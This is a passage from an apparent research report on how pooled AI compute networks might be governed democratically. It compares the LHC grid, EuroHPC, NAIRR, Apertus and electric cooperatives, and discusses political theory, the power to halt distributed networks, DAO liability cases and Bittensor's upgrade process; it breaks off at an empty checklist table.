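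The grid's members renew their commitments every year. Each experiment estimates how much computing it will need, and a Scrutiny Group of scientists examines the request. National funding agencies then pledge processing power and storage. Spain, for example, signed the grid's memorandum of understanding in 2007 and contributes 5% of the computing that three of the experiments use outside CERN.

A Computing Resources Review Board meets every April and October to discuss the requests, the pledges and what the centres delivered. According to WLCG's *Collaboration Board (CB)*, its members represent the funding agencies, CERN and the experiments, and a CERN director chairs it. CERN's *Status of Resources and Financial Plan* (2011), a paper for one of these meetings, reported the centres' recorded use alongside the experiments' needs and the pledges, so a funder could see who had fallen short.

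Each federation also has a representative on a separate Collaboration Board, which approves the minimum service a centre must provide, so contributors have a say in the standards they must meet. In May 2024 the board removed obsolete text from these rules but did not change the required service levels (WLCG, 2024).

A centre keeps control of its own machines as long as it delivers what it promised. In 2010, according to GridPP's *RAL Tier1 Resources Review* (2010), the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in Britain set its scheduler to give the LHC experiments either their pledge or 90% of the available processing power, whichever was larger. If a centre with 1,000 units of capacity has pledged 950, other sciences get the remaining 50. If the centre expands to 1,200 units, the LHC experiments get 90%, or 1,080 units, and other sciences get 120.

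Centres have generally delivered more than they promised. JINR (2025), a member institute in Russia, reports that the processing delivered consistently exceeds the pledges, and Campana (2024) puts the extra capacity at more than 40%. Both reports come from people who work on the grid. A centre can also beat its pledge by promising little. UniBE (2026), the University of Bern's grid team, cut its disk pledge for April 2026 to 500 terabytes, although it had about 2,200 in service and planned to retire none. It wanted to draw attention to what it called a "total mess" in national funding. In Hirschman's terms, Bern threatened a partial exit to strengthen its voice, though its complaint was about Swiss funders, not the grid.

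Leaving completely takes longer. The memorandum of a different CERN collaboration, CERN (2002), requires funding agencies to give at least 18 months' notice and negotiate compensation, which indicates how CERN expects its partners to behave. Governments can also end a partnership without consulting the people who run the machines. CERN's member states stopped cooperating with Russian institutes in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, but kept their agreement with JINR, an international organisation.

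The grid is the strongest evidence in this comparison that many owners can share computing for decades without one of them taking over. The physicists who use it are also well represented, because the leaders of their experiments sit on the review board. However, these physicists share a goal, and governments fund the grid. Their technical problem is also easier because computers can analyse particle collisions separately, as they did with SETI@home's radio signals. The centres therefore don't have to synchronise one set of model weights every 20 minutes.

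### EuroHPC: votes that follow the money

Europe's public supercomputers are more centralised because EuroHPC, the body that coordinates them, also buys them. EuroHPC is a joint undertaking that the European Union and more than 30 countries fund. Under the founding rules the European Union adopted in 2021, EuroHPC owns its most powerful supercomputers, and the Union pays up to half their cost. It shares ownership of mid-range machines with public authorities in the host countries, and the Union pays up to 35% of their cost. A computing centre in the host country runs each machine.

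The governing board has one representative from the European Commission and one from each participating country. They are supposed to seek consensus first. If they have to vote, the Commission casts half of all the votes as a single block, and how the countries divide the other half depends on the decision.

| Decision | How countries' votes count | What a proposal needs to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative budget, director and conditions of access | Equally | The Union's vote and at least half of the countries' votes |
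| Plans for new machines and the choice of hosts | EU members only, by number and population | The Union's vote and 55% of EU members, with 65% of their population |
| Tenders for a particular machine, or its transfer or sale | In proportion to what each country contributed to that machine | 75% of all votes |

The Union can therefore block any decision but can't pass one alone. For decisions about a particular machine, it has 50 of 100 votes and needs 25 more. A country that pays more than half of the countries' combined contribution has more than 25 votes, so it can also block a decision, while a country that pays a tenth has five. This is similar to stake-weighted voting, except that the voters are publicly known and votes can't be bought on an exchange.

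Funders also get time on the machines in proportion to what they pay. If the Union pays half the cost of a top machine, it gets half the time, and the host countries get the rest. Researchers apply for the Union's share, normally through peer review, and public-sector users pay nothing. Commercial users pay market prices and can have no more than 20% of the Union's time. The board can set different rules for projects it considers strategic, and the Union can demand immediate access for emergencies, security or defence.

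EuroHPC's rules on oversight are far more detailed than anything Covenant AI or Pluralis published. Every January, the centre that runs a machine must submit an audit report and data on who used the machine. The European Court of Auditors can inspect the accounts, and anti-fraud investigators can visit. Anyone who thinks EuroHPC has treated them badly can complain to the European Ombudsman. A country can leave after six months' notice but must still honour commitments made before it gave notice.

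Users get access and a right to complain, but no vote. The chairs of EuroHPC's member industry associations can join the discussion at board meetings, as can the chairs of two advisory groups when their subjects come up, but none of them can vote. The 2021 rules said that use of the supercomputers should "focus on civilian applications", but the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) removed those words. National ministers adopted the change after asking the European Parliament for its opinion. Citizens had elected many of the people involved, but researchers who objected to military use could not vote on the change.

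The same regulation allows private companies a much larger role in planned "AI gigafactories", which would have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as Europe's most powerful public AI facilities. The Union would pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, participating countries would pay at least as much as the Union, and a consortium would cover the rest. If the equipment cost €1 billion and the Union and the countries each paid €170 million, the consortium would pay €660 million, and the Union and the countries would each get 17% of the computing time.

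The consortium would manage the site, but a public body would have to approve any change of ownership, any significant change of purpose and any agreement to give sensitive foreign customers access. Chip suppliers can join a consortium, subject to extra safeguards against conflicts of interest, so a company could help run a site that buys its processors. These arrangements do more to protect Europe's control of the site from foreigners than to protect users' control from the consortium.

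### The US National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers access to computers, data and AI models that belong to others. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that leads it, started a pilot in January 2024 with companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NAIRR is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure, according to Government Executive (2026).

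In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a new NAIRR operations centre. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will coordinate resource providers, build a single user portal and run training. That is $7 million a year, which pays for coordination but not for a large new stock of chips. Earlier in the year, a group of senators reintroduced a bill to establish NAIRR in law, according to MeriTalk. Until Congress passes such a law, NSF and whoever later controls the budget can change the programme more easily.

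NAIRR has widened access. NSF counts more than 800 research projects and more than 25 private-sector partners, and Bruch, who works for the San Diego centre, counts about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. Users have less influence over the rules. In its call for proposals, NSF asked for a "community-based" organisation, but one that would follow the vision, goals and requirements of NSF and other federal agencies. Bruch mentions a planned user forum and ways to give feedback. These could improve the service, particularly if the centre publishes its replies, but users would have no power to replace its managers or to stop a company from withdrawing its contribution.

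### Who decided how to train Apertus?

Switzerland has used a public supercomputer to train a language model from scratch. In September 2025, two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text, around 40% of it in languages other than English. Training the larger model took roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb (6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens), about 13 times as many as Covenant-72B.

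ETH Zurich runs the supercomputing centre, whose Alps machine supplied up to 4,096 GPUs for the training. Researchers and engineers at the three institutions chose the model's design, languages and text. Swiss taxpayers paid for most of the project but didn't vote on these choices. The developers also drew up a charter of Swiss values, including neutrality and consensus, to guide the model's answers on controversial subjects. They asked a small sample of residents whether they agreed with the charter, but the residents had no power to overrule the developers.

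Website owners could influence Apertus's training text more directly than most members of the public could. The developers left out text from sites that had asked AI companies' web crawlers to stay away, and they applied recent requests to text collected years earlier. A newspaper could therefore keep its articles out of the training text.

After training, the developers published the weights under an Apache licence, along with the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the means to reconstruct the training text. Anyone who disagrees with the developers' choices can inspect them and train the model further. But the most expensive decisions had already been made. Someone who wanted more Romansh, one of Switzerland's national languages, in the original training would have to persuade the universities or find several million GPU hours elsewhere.

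### Rural electric cooperatives

Rural electric cooperatives give users more control, at least on paper, because customers own the equipment and elect the people who run it. Americans began setting them up in the 1930s, with cheap federal loans, because private companies didn't think it worthwhile to run power lines to remote farms. There are now more than 800. At LPEA, a cooperative in Colorado, a household's vote counts as much as a large customer's, according to LPEA's *Democracy at your Cooperative*.

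Most members of rural electric cooperatives don't vote in cooperative elections. *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?*, a 2016 article from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), which campaigns for local ownership, used US Department of Agriculture voting data to show that more than 70% of the cooperatives had turnouts below 10%. One in Kentucky averaged just under 3%. Because of the article's age and its use of examples from 2006 to 2011, it can't establish the national rate today.

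More recent local figures are similar. Prairie Rivers Network's *Energy democracy in action inside a rural co-op election* (2025) reports that about 500 people, or about 3% of the more than 15,000 members, attended a southern Illinois cooperative's annual meeting in 2025. They re-elected all three incumbents over one challenger. In the same year, more than 8,300 people voted at SMECO in Maryland, up from 7,400 the year before, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Over 8300 vote in SMECO election* (2025). SMECO has over 170,000 connections, so turnout was about 5%, or a little higher if some members have several connections, even though household bills had recently risen by an average of $13 a month.

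Other kinds of cooperatives may do no better. Kenkel, in *How Democratic is Your Cooperative?*, cites a study that found average participation of just over 6%, and says that about 13% of stockholders vote in ordinary companies. The 70% shareholder turnout that Fritsch and colleagues cite is much higher, probably because it counts shares rather than people, and large investors vote much more often than small ones.

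Low turnout might mean that a cooperative's members are content, but only if the cooperative holds elections. According to Southern Changes' *A Question of Power*, the manager of a cooperative in the Mississippi Delta said low turnout showed that members were content. But its all-white board, in an area where about 40% of the population was African American, had repeatedly reappointed itself without an election. It had also charged households more than twice as much for electricity as it charged large farmers for irrigation.

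Boards can also discourage opponents without cancelling elections. Some cooperatives let directors collect absent members' proxy votes, much as managers did in the companies Berle and Means described. A study of 313 southern cooperatives, described by The Rural Blog (2016), found that many gave ordinary members no way to get onto the ballot by petition or by nomination at a meeting. Men held 90% of the 3,051 board seats, and 95% of directors were white. Six years later, a survey by campaigners for reform found that many cooperatives in the Southeast still didn't publish their bylaws, according to The Rural Blog's *Groups seeking more democracy and better service for the poor* (2022). Readers can check that finding on the cooperatives' websites.

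Members of electric cooperatives have sometimes replaced their leaders. In 2018 a newspaper reported that the part-time directors of Tri-County Electric Cooperative in South Carolina were collecting about $52,000 a year each, far more than directors elsewhere. Members forced a special meeting that August and voted the board out. Pedernales Electric Cooperative in Texas opened its board elections to outside candidates after members sued in 2007, and newcomers won seats the following year. In both cases, members came to share a grievance through publicity and could act on it through a meeting or a court.

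Contested elections also happen without a scandal. LPEA (2025) reports that in its 2025 election, one district's winner beat a rival by 1,075 votes to 739, and another district had at least three candidates.

Low turnout makes a takeover easier for both reformers and insiders. At the Illinois meeting, 251 votes would have been a majority of those present, though less than 2% of the membership. A few hundred determined farmers could replace the Illinois board over several elections without buying anything, whereas taking over a Bittensor subnet requires money.

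Leaving an electric cooperative is much harder than voting in it. Most members can't choose another company's power lines, so they would have to move house or generate their own electricity. They may also wait decades for their share of the money the cooperative has retained. The turnout figures suggest that being unable to leave doesn't make members take more interest in elections. Making it difficult for GPU owners to leave a compute network might therefore keep their machines there without persuading them to take part in its decisions.

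### Could members own AI compute?

The cooperative form can work for AI services. READ-COOP, a European cooperative based in Austria, runs Transkribus, which uses AI to transcribe handwritten documents. Its members include archives, libraries and universities that need the service for their own collections. European law gives each member of this type of cooperative one vote by default, however many shares it holds. But handwriting models need far less computing than a large language model, so READ-COOP's experience is weak evidence of how members would share the cost of one.

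A large cooperative might be able to afford the hardware for a run like Covenant-72B. If a server with eight B200s costs $500,000, seventeen would cost $8.5 million, or about $570 for each member of a cooperative as big as the Illinois one, before electricity, buildings and staff. But the cooperative would have to replace the servers within a few years, whereas power lines last for decades. Most households also have no reason to train a model, though they need electricity every day. Universities, hospitals or small companies that already rent GPUs would be more natural members.

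Members of a computing cooperative would still have to decide how to divide votes. If each member had one vote, the smallest members could decide how to spend the largest member's money, which might put off the institutions with the most to contribute. EuroHPC avoids this by linking votes on each machine to contributions, but this leaves small contributors with very little power over it. A cooperative could use equal votes to elect its board and adopt its rules, while dividing computing time according to what members paid. Alicante's farmers similarly kept votes separate from shares of the resource, trading water but not votes.

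### Which features went with influence?

| | Who owns the equipment | Who allocates its use | Who votes | Who audits | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC grid | CERN, universities and laboratories | Each centre, subject to its pledge | Federations have representatives; funders and experiments sit on the review board | Scrutiny Group and review board | By cutting its pledge or giving notice |
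| EuroHPC | EuroHPC, sometimes with host countries | EuroHPC for the Union's share; host countries for theirs | The Union has half; countries share the rest | Outside auditors and the European Court of Auditors | Six months' notice |
| NAIRR | Public centres and companies | NSF and its partners | Users have no vote | NSF, under federal grant rules | A provider stops offering resources |
| Apertus | ETH Zurich | The universities and the supercomputing centre | The public had no vote | Swiss federal auditors | Anyone can continue from the published model |
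| Electric cooperatives | Members, jointly | The elected board | One vote per member | Outside accountants; state regulators in some places | By moving away or generating power |

Contributors had the most influence where the network regularly needed new contributions from them. Funding agencies make new pledges to the LHC grid every year, so an agency can reduce its support without waiting for a crisis. A country that has already paid for a EuroHPC machine has less to withhold, which makes its vote on that machine more important. The volunteers on World Community Grid could withdraw their computers at any time but had no formal say when IBM gave the project away.

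Users had real influence only where they could replace the board or belonged to an organisation with a seat on the governing body. Public ownership generally gave them free or cheap access, which is valuable to a university that can't afford its own GPUs. It also gave them published rules and somebody to complain to. But their influence over what the machines were for came through national governments, which have many other priorities.

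Audits seem to help mainly when somebody can act on them. The grid's funders can respond to a shortfall at the next review, and Tri-County's members could remove directors once they learned about the pay. If a compute network published every payment but gave contributors no way to replace its validator, they could check the payments but would lack the power that Tri-County's members had over their directors.

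These five cases are too few to establish which features caused the influence, because they differ in at least five ways. The LHC grid has yearly pledges, independent scrutiny, members who know one another and a shared purpose. It also had CERN, an organisation physicists already trusted, to bring the members together. Any of these might explain its success, or its success may depend on all of them.

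The choice of cases adds to the problem. Successful grids publish their statistics and journalists write about badly run cooperatives, but neither source covers ordinary institutions. Even a broad survey can miss them. UW Center for Cooperatives (2025) asked 3,594 American cooperatives, insurance mutuals and credit unions about their governance and got usable answers from only 436, or 12%. Those that take governance seriously were probably more willing to reply.

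Electric cooperatives offer the best chance of a fairer test because hundreds of them do nearly the same job. Researchers could follow those that introduced online voting or nomination by petition and compare them with similar cooperatives that kept their old rules. If turnout rose but incumbents still faced no opponents, easier voting alone would not be enough to produce contested elections. If challengers began to win and boards changed their policies, a compute network would have much better evidence for opening its own ballot to contributors.

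## Political theory and law: what democratic control would require

Letting contributors vote would not give them much control if the organisers still decided what they voted on. The American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), set out five criteria for people who want to govern themselves as equals:

- Effective participation. Before a decision, all members have an adequate and equal chance to say what they want and why.
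- Equal votes. When the members finally decide, each person's vote counts the same.
- Informed judgement. Members have the time and information to work out which choice would suit them best.
- Control of the agenda. Members choose which questions they will decide, and can take back decisions they have handed to somebody else.
- Inclusion. Nearly every adult who has to live under the rules counts as a member.

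Dahl treated these criteria as an ideal that no government fully meets. They are therefore better for finding where a network falls short than for classifying networks as democratic or undemocratic.

It is debatable whether anyone has a right to democratic control of a compute network. In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), Dahl argued that if people are entitled to govern a state because they have to obey its decisions, employees are entitled to govern the firms they work for, and that owning shares gives no such right. One objection is that employees can resign, but citizens can also move to another town, and nobody thinks this cancels their right to vote where they live now. That reply is weak when applied to someone who can switch a GPU to another network the same evening. It is stronger for a contributor whose earnings are locked up for months, or for a clinic that has built its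 record-keeping around the network's model.

Between votes, members also need some way to hold the people who run the network to account. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A public record of every payment doesn't meet this definition, because nobody has to answer questions about it. When Covenant AI left Bittensor, Steeves replied to its accusations within a day, but he did so by choice, and no forum was responsible for judging his answers.

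Bovens also discussed the "problem of many hands". When many people contribute to a decision, a forum can rarely tell who was responsible for it. The forum can blame the organisation, its leaders, every member equally, or each member for their own part. Pooled networks have this problem because they are designed to have many contributors. American courts have had to choose among these options.

### What access and ownership leave out

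*Democratising AI* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and four colleagues, distinguishes four things people may mean by the phrase: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of its profits, and wider influence over its governance, meaning decisions about how people build, use and release it.

Covenant-72B did well on the first three aims because it had published weights, many contributors and token payments. But Covenant AI made the main decisions, so the run did very little to democratise governance. Pluralis's sliced models might share profits more reliably, but only by restricting use, so the four aims can conflict.

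Seger and her colleagues warn against equating democratisation with access. If a company releases a model that makes convincing fake recordings of people's voices, more people can use it, but those whose voices it copies have had no say in the decision. A democratic body might have released it with safeguards or withheld it.

Dispersed ownership helps participation, since owners can threaten to leave, but by itself it does nothing for equal votes or control of the agenda.

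### Who should have a vote?

| Possible voters | Reason to include them | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Machine owners | They supply the work and can withdraw it | They may profit from uses that harm other people |
| Token holders | They lose money if the network does badly | A rival can buy tokens, vote and sell them again |
| Users | They depend on the service | They may vote for prices too low to pay the owners |
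| Everyone affected | They bear harms that they did not choose | Nobody can list them in advance |

Dahl considered the widest of these electorates in *After the Revolution?* (1970). He thought that giving a say to everyone affected by a decision was probably the best general principle of inclusion, although he saw serious problems in applying it. The philosopher Robert Goodin described one of these problems in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). The principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which in turn depends on who may vote. Goodin concluded that the principle, taken seriously, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

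A compute network could use different electorates for different decisions. Machine owners know most about maintenance schedules and hardware requirements, and are hurt most by mistakes in them. Prices also affect users. Releasing a powerful model can affect people who have never heard of the network, so a panel of randomly chosen citizens might judge a release better than owners or users would.

Somebody then has to decide which electorate votes on each proposal. An organiser who can label a change to the training text as "maintenance" still controls the agenda, so members would need a way to challenge the label before the vote.

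### One vote per person or one per token

Voting by token is popular largely because software can count tokens without knowing who owns them. It gives more votes to people with more money, which breaks Dahl's second criterion however high the turnout. It can also make the result hard to interpret. In October 2026, holders of Starknet's token voted on whether to investigate making the network independent of Ethereum, which it relies on for security. The Block's *Starknet community overwhelmingly backs research into becoming an independent post-quantum Layer 1* (2026) reports that more than 93.5% of the voting power supported the idea and that over 2,800 wallets took part. Those figures don't show whether nearly every wallet supported the idea or a few large wallets outvoted 2,000 small ones.

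The Starknet vote was better in other respects. StarkWare, which develops the network, didn't vote. The holders were deciding on research, and they would have to vote again before any move. They also had two weeks from the first public mention of the idea to the close of the poll. But StarkWare's chief executive had raised the idea, so the company still had a large influence on the agenda.

Equal votes require a way to stop one person from voting many times. The computer scientist John Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that this is practically impossible unless some trusted authority vouches for identities. Later designers have tried to make that authority less intrusive:

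- In-person meetings. Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues proposed in *Proof-of-Personhood* (2017) that people gather in many places at the same moment and each receive one digital token. Nobody can be in two places at once. Organisers of a meeting could still hand out extra tokens, so attendees have to watch them.
- Iris scans. World, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, photographs people's eyes to check that they have not registered before. Kenya suspended its scanning in 2023 and Spain ordered a halt in 2024, both over how it handled personal data.
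- Anonymous credentials. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues describe in *Personhood Credentials* (2024) how an issuer could check a person once and give them a cryptographic credential. The holder could then prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing which one.

A single issuer of credentials could refuse people it dislikes, so Adler and colleagues favour having several. But if a network accepts credentials from five issuers that don't compare their lists, one person can get five votes. That may be tolerable, since a rich token holder can buy far more than five.

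Even a federation of universities, which has little need for such checks, would have to choose between one vote per university and one per researcher, and those rules could produce opposite results.

### The case against democratising AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) that involving more people in more decisions about AI would often be a mistake. He was writing about AI in general, but his five objections also apply to compute networks.

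He argues first that the demand for participation rests on weak grounds, because most decisions about AI do not need democratic approval. A state can imprison people who ignore its laws, but a company that picks a chatbot's training text can't. In *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* (2023), Merel Noorman and Tsjalling Swierstra give a reason to require approval in more cases. When AI becomes part of an energy grid or another essential service, its decisions bind people whether or not they agree. A pooled network that trains one model among hundreds has little of this power, but it would have much more if it became a country's main source of AI.

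Himmelreich also thinks new forms of participation are redundant because elected governments, regulators and courts already make rules for AI. This argument is persuasive for a company whose users live in one democracy. But a compute network may have contributors in thirty countries, some without free elections, and none of those countries' voters can choose who holds its upgrade key.

His third objection is that participation takes time that busy or poor people may not have, so those who turn up are often unrepresentative. Low turnout in electric cooperatives supports this objection. One reply is to choose people at random and pay them. Paying 100 contributors $200 a day to spend two days choosing training text would cost $40,000, less than 0.5% of the $8.5 million that seventeen suitable servers might cost.

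In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran an experiment called *Collective Constitutional AI*. About 1,000 Americans suggested rules for a chatbot's behaviour and voted on one another's suggestions online, and Anthropic trained a test model on the result. The experiment is evidence that ordinary people can contribute usefully to a technical project, but it is not an example of public control, because Anthropic decided how to turn the suggestions into training instructions and which model to sell.

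Himmelreich's remaining objections are about justice. Participants tend to concentrate on their immediate problems and can overlook people who aren't there. A vote is also often the wrong remedy for someone whom an AI system has treated unfairly, since the majority may be happy with the system. Both are good reasons to give a network's members individual rights that no vote can remove, such as a right to appeal against exclusion, but not to leave the other decisions to its founders.

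Himmelreich wants to make the administration that already governs AI more democratic, and he does not defend rule by companies. He ends by suggesting that the real issue is how to democratise AI, not whether to. A compute network could follow his advice by letting its engineers set learning rates and making those engineers answer to an elected board.

### Who can stop the network?

The most drastic consequence a forum can impose on a harmful network is to halt it. That requires someone who is able to do so, but many designers of dispersed networks want nobody to have that power, because it could also be used to halt a harmless network.

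Kryś and colleagues point out that even a published model needs specialised machines to serve many people, usually in large data centres whose operators can turn them off. A model that independent owners trained and ran without any centre might lack such an off switch. They think this could be dangerous, and it would also make the model harder for governments to supervise. They accept that intervention may be unnecessary if such models stay far behind the best ones and society has good defences. They also see benefits. For example, hospitals or companies could help train a model without handing their private data to a central organisation.

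Alexander Long, who founded Pluralis, reaches a different conclusion in *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). He argues that dividing a model among independently controlled machines would reduce the risks of the most advanced AI, and that the network's new forms of governance and potential scale would change those risks considerably. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but his comparison is fair. A company can use a model on its own servers without asking anyone, and nobody can recall a model after its release, whereas a divided model needs many owners to keep cooperating.

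Whether those owners could stop it depends on how much they agree. Suppose a network divides its model into seven slices, and eight independent owners hold copies of each. The model stops working only if all eight holders of at least one slice switch off. If each owner has a 90% chance of agreeing to stop, independently of the others, the chance that the model stops is about 98%. If each has a 50% chance, it falls to about 3%. Owners could stop something that almost all of them found appalling, but not something that divided them. Both figures assume that no newcomers take the empty places, and people were queuing to join Pluralis's own run.

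That run did have an off switch, in Pluralis's control of the first and last slices, but only because it was not fully decentralised.

Tornado Cash, the payment-mixing program that the US sanctioned in 2022, shows what happens when nobody keeps the power to shut a system down. In 2020, its developers had made the core programs unchangeable and given up control of them. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction those programs under the law it had used, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. But in August 2025, a New York jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

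A network might reduce the conflict by giving a few people the power to pause a training run but not to direct it. For example, any three of five elected guardians could pause a run for 72 hours, after which it would resume unless the members voted to extend the pause. The guardians could not change the software, the pay or the rules. They might still abuse their position by threatening pauses when a delay would be expensive, so members would need to be able to dismiss them quickly. This arrangement gives up some protection against capture, since a court or a criminal could pressure three people more easily than three hundred.

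### Who is liable when a network breaks the law?

Two federal cases in California have tested whether an organisation can avoid legal responsibility by handing control to token holders. A compute network whose members vote with tokens could face the same arguments, although neither case involved AI training.

The Ooki case concerned software for betting on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company that first ran it, bZeroX, held administrator keys that let it change the code, pause trading and direct deposits. In August 2021 it passed control to a DAO made up of token holders. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates this kind of trading in the US, alleged that the founders hoped to make the operation "enforcement-proof" (Fintech and Digital Assets, *What's Next for DAOs in the Wake of the Ooki Decision*, 2023).

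In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the DAO was an unincorporated association that the CFTC could sue like a company. The court found three violations and fined the DAO $214,514 for each, or $643,542 in total. It also ordered the DAO's website to close, which the judge thought might be the only way to make his ban on further trading effective. The DAO's voters were dispersed, but it still relied on one website to bring in customers.

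Nobody defended Ooki DAO in court, so the judge took the CFTC's factual claims as true. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* reports that a default judgment like this has limited weight as a precedent. Any member who appeared in court to defend the DAO might have exposed themselves to personal liability.

The CFTC defined the DAO's members as the token holders who had voted. Under that definition, someone who votes once to make the software safer may be liable for what it does, while a rich holder who never votes is not. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented when the agency brought the case, partly because this would discourage people from taking part in governance. Dahl's first criterion is hard to meet if taking part is legally dangerous.

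*Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) involved a different set of members, four of the large investors in Lido, a service that stakes ether for its customers. Andrew Samuels had bought about 132 Lido tokens and sold them at a loss. He sued the investors and the DAO itself, claiming that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities. A company that appeared in court on Lido's side argued that Lido was only software. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed, pointing out that Lido kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees.

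Under California law, people who run a business together for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they don't intend to. Chhabria ruled that Samuels had described a partnership well enough for his case to continue, and that three of the investors, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, could be partners in it. Dragonfly had allegedly used its tokens to vote for a sale of more tokens to itself. Chhabria dismissed the claim against the fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had said too little about its part in running Lido.

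Each partner is liable for all of a partnership's debts. If a court ordered Lido to pay $10 million, the winners could try to collect all of it from one partner, who would then have to recover the other partners' shares from them. Chhabria left open how far the partnership extended. It might include only the founders, or everyone who had ever voted or owned a token. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that someone who buys tokens later could become responsible for old debts, which would put buyers off.

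Chhabria was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so he assumed that Samuels's allegations were true. His ruling is therefore a better guide to the law than to who controlled Lido. It does mean that large holders can't rely on the label "DAO" to protect them from liability.

The usual way to limit this liability is to form a recognised legal body. A Wyoming law that took effect in July 2024 created a type of association for DAOs with at least 100 members and a non-profit purpose. The association can own property and go to court, and members don't owe its debts merely because they belong to it. Uniswap's token holders voted to set one up in 2025. This legal form makes voting safer for members, but anyone the network harms may be able to collect only what the association itself owns. To be accountable, a network would also need insurance or a reserve.

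Legislators have begun to define control as well. The version of the CLARITY Act that the US House of Representatives passed in July 2025 would give lighter treatment to "mature" blockchains. Among other conditions, no person or group under common control could change a mature blockchain's rules alone or direct 20% or more of the votes. Like the Nakamoto coefficient, this test considers voting power, but it would also apply to someone who held an upgrade key and no tokens.

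In *Tulip Trading v. Van der Laan* (2023), Britain's Court of Appeal considered Walch's question of whether software developers owe duties to the people who depend on them. It decided that a claim against Bitcoin developers should go to trial, but the case ended before trial, so the question is still open in Britain.

### Bittensor's upgrade rules

Bittensor would probably fail the House's test of control. According to Blockworks' *Token Transparency*, three employees of one foundation still held the upgrade keys in October 2026, and any two of them can also pause the blockchain. Bittensor's *Governance*, a guide from July, states that "there is no on-chain voting today". Bittensor's developers had removed an earlier "senate" of validators with large stakes.

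This power affects contributors' income. Bittensor's *Releases* lists an October 2026 upgrade that lets each subnet's owner change the split of the subnet's new tokens once a week. Miners must receive at least 33%, and the owner, who previously received 18%, can now take between 0% and 33%. The upgrade did not immediately change payments, and an owner who took too much might lose miners to other subnets. But miners had no vote on the upgrade and have none on the split.

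Bittensor does better on information. The Rao Foundation's release notes for *subtensor v452* (August 2026) explain how anyone can rebuild an upgrade from its public source code and check that it matches the version the key holders approved. This check would expose a secret change, but only programmers could do it, and it doesn't show whether an upgrade is a good idea.

The developers plan to replace the key holders' direct power with a process that Taostats' *Governance* (2026), a guide from a company that publishes Bittensor data, describes as a "community, democratic process". Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out the steps:

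1. One of up to 20 appointed proposers submits a change.
2. A panel of three appointed members, the Triumvirate, has seven days to consider it. Two votes in favour send it forward, and otherwise it fails.
3. Up to 32 reviewers then have between one and two days to respond, with more time as objections accumulate. If 75% vote yes, the change takes effect at once. If 51% vote no, it is cancelled. In every other case it takes effect when the time runs out.

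Sixteen of the reviewers are the accounts with the largest stakes among those registered on Bittensor's central network. The other sixteen own the subnets with the highest token prices. An account can hold only one of these owner seats, however many successful subnets it has, but a person with several accounts could get more.

With all 32 places filled, cancelling a change takes 17 votes. The change would still go through if 16 reviewers objected and nobody supported it. If ten reviewers never vote, 17 of the other 22 have to object to cancel it. A change could therefore take effect with the active support of one proposer and two Triumvirate members.

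This default is reasonable in one respect: reviewers may be busy or uninterested, and requiring them to approve every change could delay an urgent repair. The plan also has some protection against sudden takeovers. The network calculates stakes as a moving average, a new account must wait about 30 days to qualify, and a subnet must be at least 180 days old before its owner can take a seat. The reviewers change every 60 days. If they were independent, they would be a real check on the Triumvirate, which has none today.

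It would still fall well short of democratic control by Dahl's criteria. People who supply GPUs to a subnet or use its models get no vote. The reviewers vote as equals, but they owe their seats to wealth or the market price of a token. Outsiders have only a day or two to study a complicated upgrade and persuade 17 reviewers to stop it.

Control of the agenda is the weakest point. Only the appointed proposers can put forward a change, though others may pitch ideas to them. The same process governs appointments, so removing a Triumvirate member would need two votes from the Triumvirate. Any two members who supported each other could stay as long as they liked. The consequences Bovens describes would also be missing, because the reviewers could cancel a decision but not dismiss the people who made it.

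The new system did not appear to be running by late 2026. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported in May that Steeves expected it that summer. In August, Bittensor's plan still carried a warning that the system was not in use and that a privileged key governed upgrades. On 11 November, Bittensor's list of releases did not include it among the finished or next upgrades. The list may be incomplete, but it would be strange to omit such a large change. In June, Steeves set a target of about December 2027 for fully decentralising the network.

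Even an announcement that the system was live would need checking, because the last stage does nothing until reviewers fill the seats. Until then, the Triumvirate would decide alone, as before.

### A checklist of evidence

The checklist adds two requirements to Dahl's and Bovens's, a way to stop harm and a legally responsible body.

| Criterion | Evidence that would satisfy it | Evidence that would not be enough |
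|---|---|---|
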